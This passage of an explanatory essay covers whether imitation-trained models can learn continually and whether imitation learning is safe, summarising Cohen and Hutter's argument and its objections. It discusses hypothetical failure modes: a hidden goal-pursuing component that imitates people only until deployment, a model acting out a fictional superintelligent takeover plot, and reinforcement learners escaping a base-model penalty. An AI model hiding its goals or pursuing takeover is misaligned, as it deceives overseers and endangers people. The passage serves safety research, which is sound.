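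Others asked whether a very long context would let a model simulate the learning process. Byrnes thought not, even if the context contained all 10 million moves. Another commenter explained that in a single pass, a network with D layers can carry out only about D successive learning steps, however much text it reads. The commenter considered this a weakness of the standard architecture and thought a network with a large memory that it updates as it reads might avoid it. Someone else reported that a network with such a memory had learned to imitate a simple strategy for finding the best of several slot machines. It had trained on runs of 50 steps but continued to learn successfully up to step 100. This task is much simpler than inventing a field of mathematics, but the result shows that imitation can sometimes copy a learning process for longer than the demonstrations lasted.

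Other replies proposed changing the weights. The company Sakana has developed a method in which one network reads a document and produces an update to a language model's weights. Developers can also train each new model on the successful work of the previous one. Byrnes did not rule out that some such system could learn continually, but he argued that the new ability would then come from whatever process updates the weights. Its success would therefore not show that imitation can provide continual learning.

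A commenter also cited a paper in which an imitator seemed to outperform the reinforcement learner it had copied. Byrnes pointed out that the imitator had probably seen later and better attempts than the paper's graph showed, and the commenter agreed. A clearer test would be to end the demonstrations while the original learner was still improving, then check whether the imitator outperformed everything it had seen. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 do not settle whether imitators can do this, because the proofs seem to rely mostly on existing concepts.

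### The safety of imitation

An imitator's limits can also make it safer. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible.

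One objection is that a system that imitates people perfectly in training may not keep doing so afterwards. It might contain a part with its own goal, which imitates people only until the developers deploy the system. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this part would only approve the imitation. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training would tend to gradually remove the part. They admit that the argument is not decisive and depends on how the network works.

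David Krueger also suggested that "achieve this as well as possible" may be a simpler description of some human behaviour than "achieve this as a person would". An imitator that adopted the simpler description might pursue a goal by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human behaviour is optimal in this sense, and that a system clever enough to take over the world could tell the two descriptions apart. Training would also penalise it for confusing them.

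The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that treats itself as a character in a story about a superintelligent AI and acts out the plot. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author could not devise a plan that would really take over the world, so an accurate imitation of the author would not contain one. This reply relies on the limit, so it is weaker if a model can combine what many authors know or find plans that none of them could.

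A commenter on the paper objected that people's behaviour so far shows little about what they would do with sudden, enormous power, since most have never had the chance to take over the world and some would surely try. Another replied that there would probably be many imitators, none of which would become all-powerful overnight, and that almost nobody would want humanity to die out. This reply is a reasonable defence of the claim about extinction, but it is less reassuring about fraud, cruelty or dictatorship, which people have demonstrated many times. The argument also assumes that the demonstrations come from humans, which is no longer always true.

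Some methods of outperforming human demonstrators weaken the safety assurance that imitation provides more than others. Low-temperature sampling still produces mostly familiar actions. Hubinger and colleagues think predicting the writing of future researchers could be as safe as imitation and achieve more, though never more than some conceivable human could. Reinforcement learning is not limited to what a conceivable human could do.

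Developers often try to keep some of the safety of imitation by penalising a reinforcement learner for departing from its base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty may not reliably control an advanced agent when the base model only predicts what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor is uncertain and may give some probability to an action the person would never choose. Suppose it gives such an action a 1% probability, and the action earns 10 points more than any alternative. Under the earlier formula with β = 1, training raises the action's probability to more than 99%. A base model that matched the person exactly would have given the action zero probability, and training would have left it at zero.

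An imitator could instead ask for help when it is uncertain. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a system that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and consults the demonstrator the rest of the time. If it is confident that a driver would brake at least 60% of the time and steer away at least 30%, it brakes 60% of the time, steers away 30%, and lets the driver decide the other 10%. The requests quickly become rarer as it learns, and the outcomes should be much the same as if the demonstrator had been in control. This makes imitation safer, but it doesn't make the system more skilful than the demonstrator.

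*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent meant to gain some of that skill while staying cautious. The agent pursues a reward, is pessimistic about what it doesn't know, and consults a human mentor less and less over time. The paper proves that the agent's performance at least approaches the mentor's. Its proof that the agent surpasses the mentor covers only a toy example, and it gives informal reasons to expect the same elsewhere. An agent guaranteed to eventually perform as well as possible in any environment could not be safe, because it would have to keep trying actions whose consequences it doesn't know.

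Continual learning creates a similar difficulty. Byrnes has pointed out that if developers add a separate learning process to an imitator, it gradually stops being a pure imitator, and the argument for its safety no longer applies. Someone who favours imitation replied that developers could train the system to imitate how people learn as well as what they do. That would preserve the safety argument, but it requires the ability that Byrnes thinks imitation cannot provide.

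Imitators might still help make more capable systems safe. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests using them as research assistants, while predicting that other methods will outperform imitation in the long run. Fast copies of a good researcher could do a lot of useful work without exceeding that researcher's ability. But they would first have to match the researcher's judgment, which even models with further training did not do on Epoch AI's tasks.
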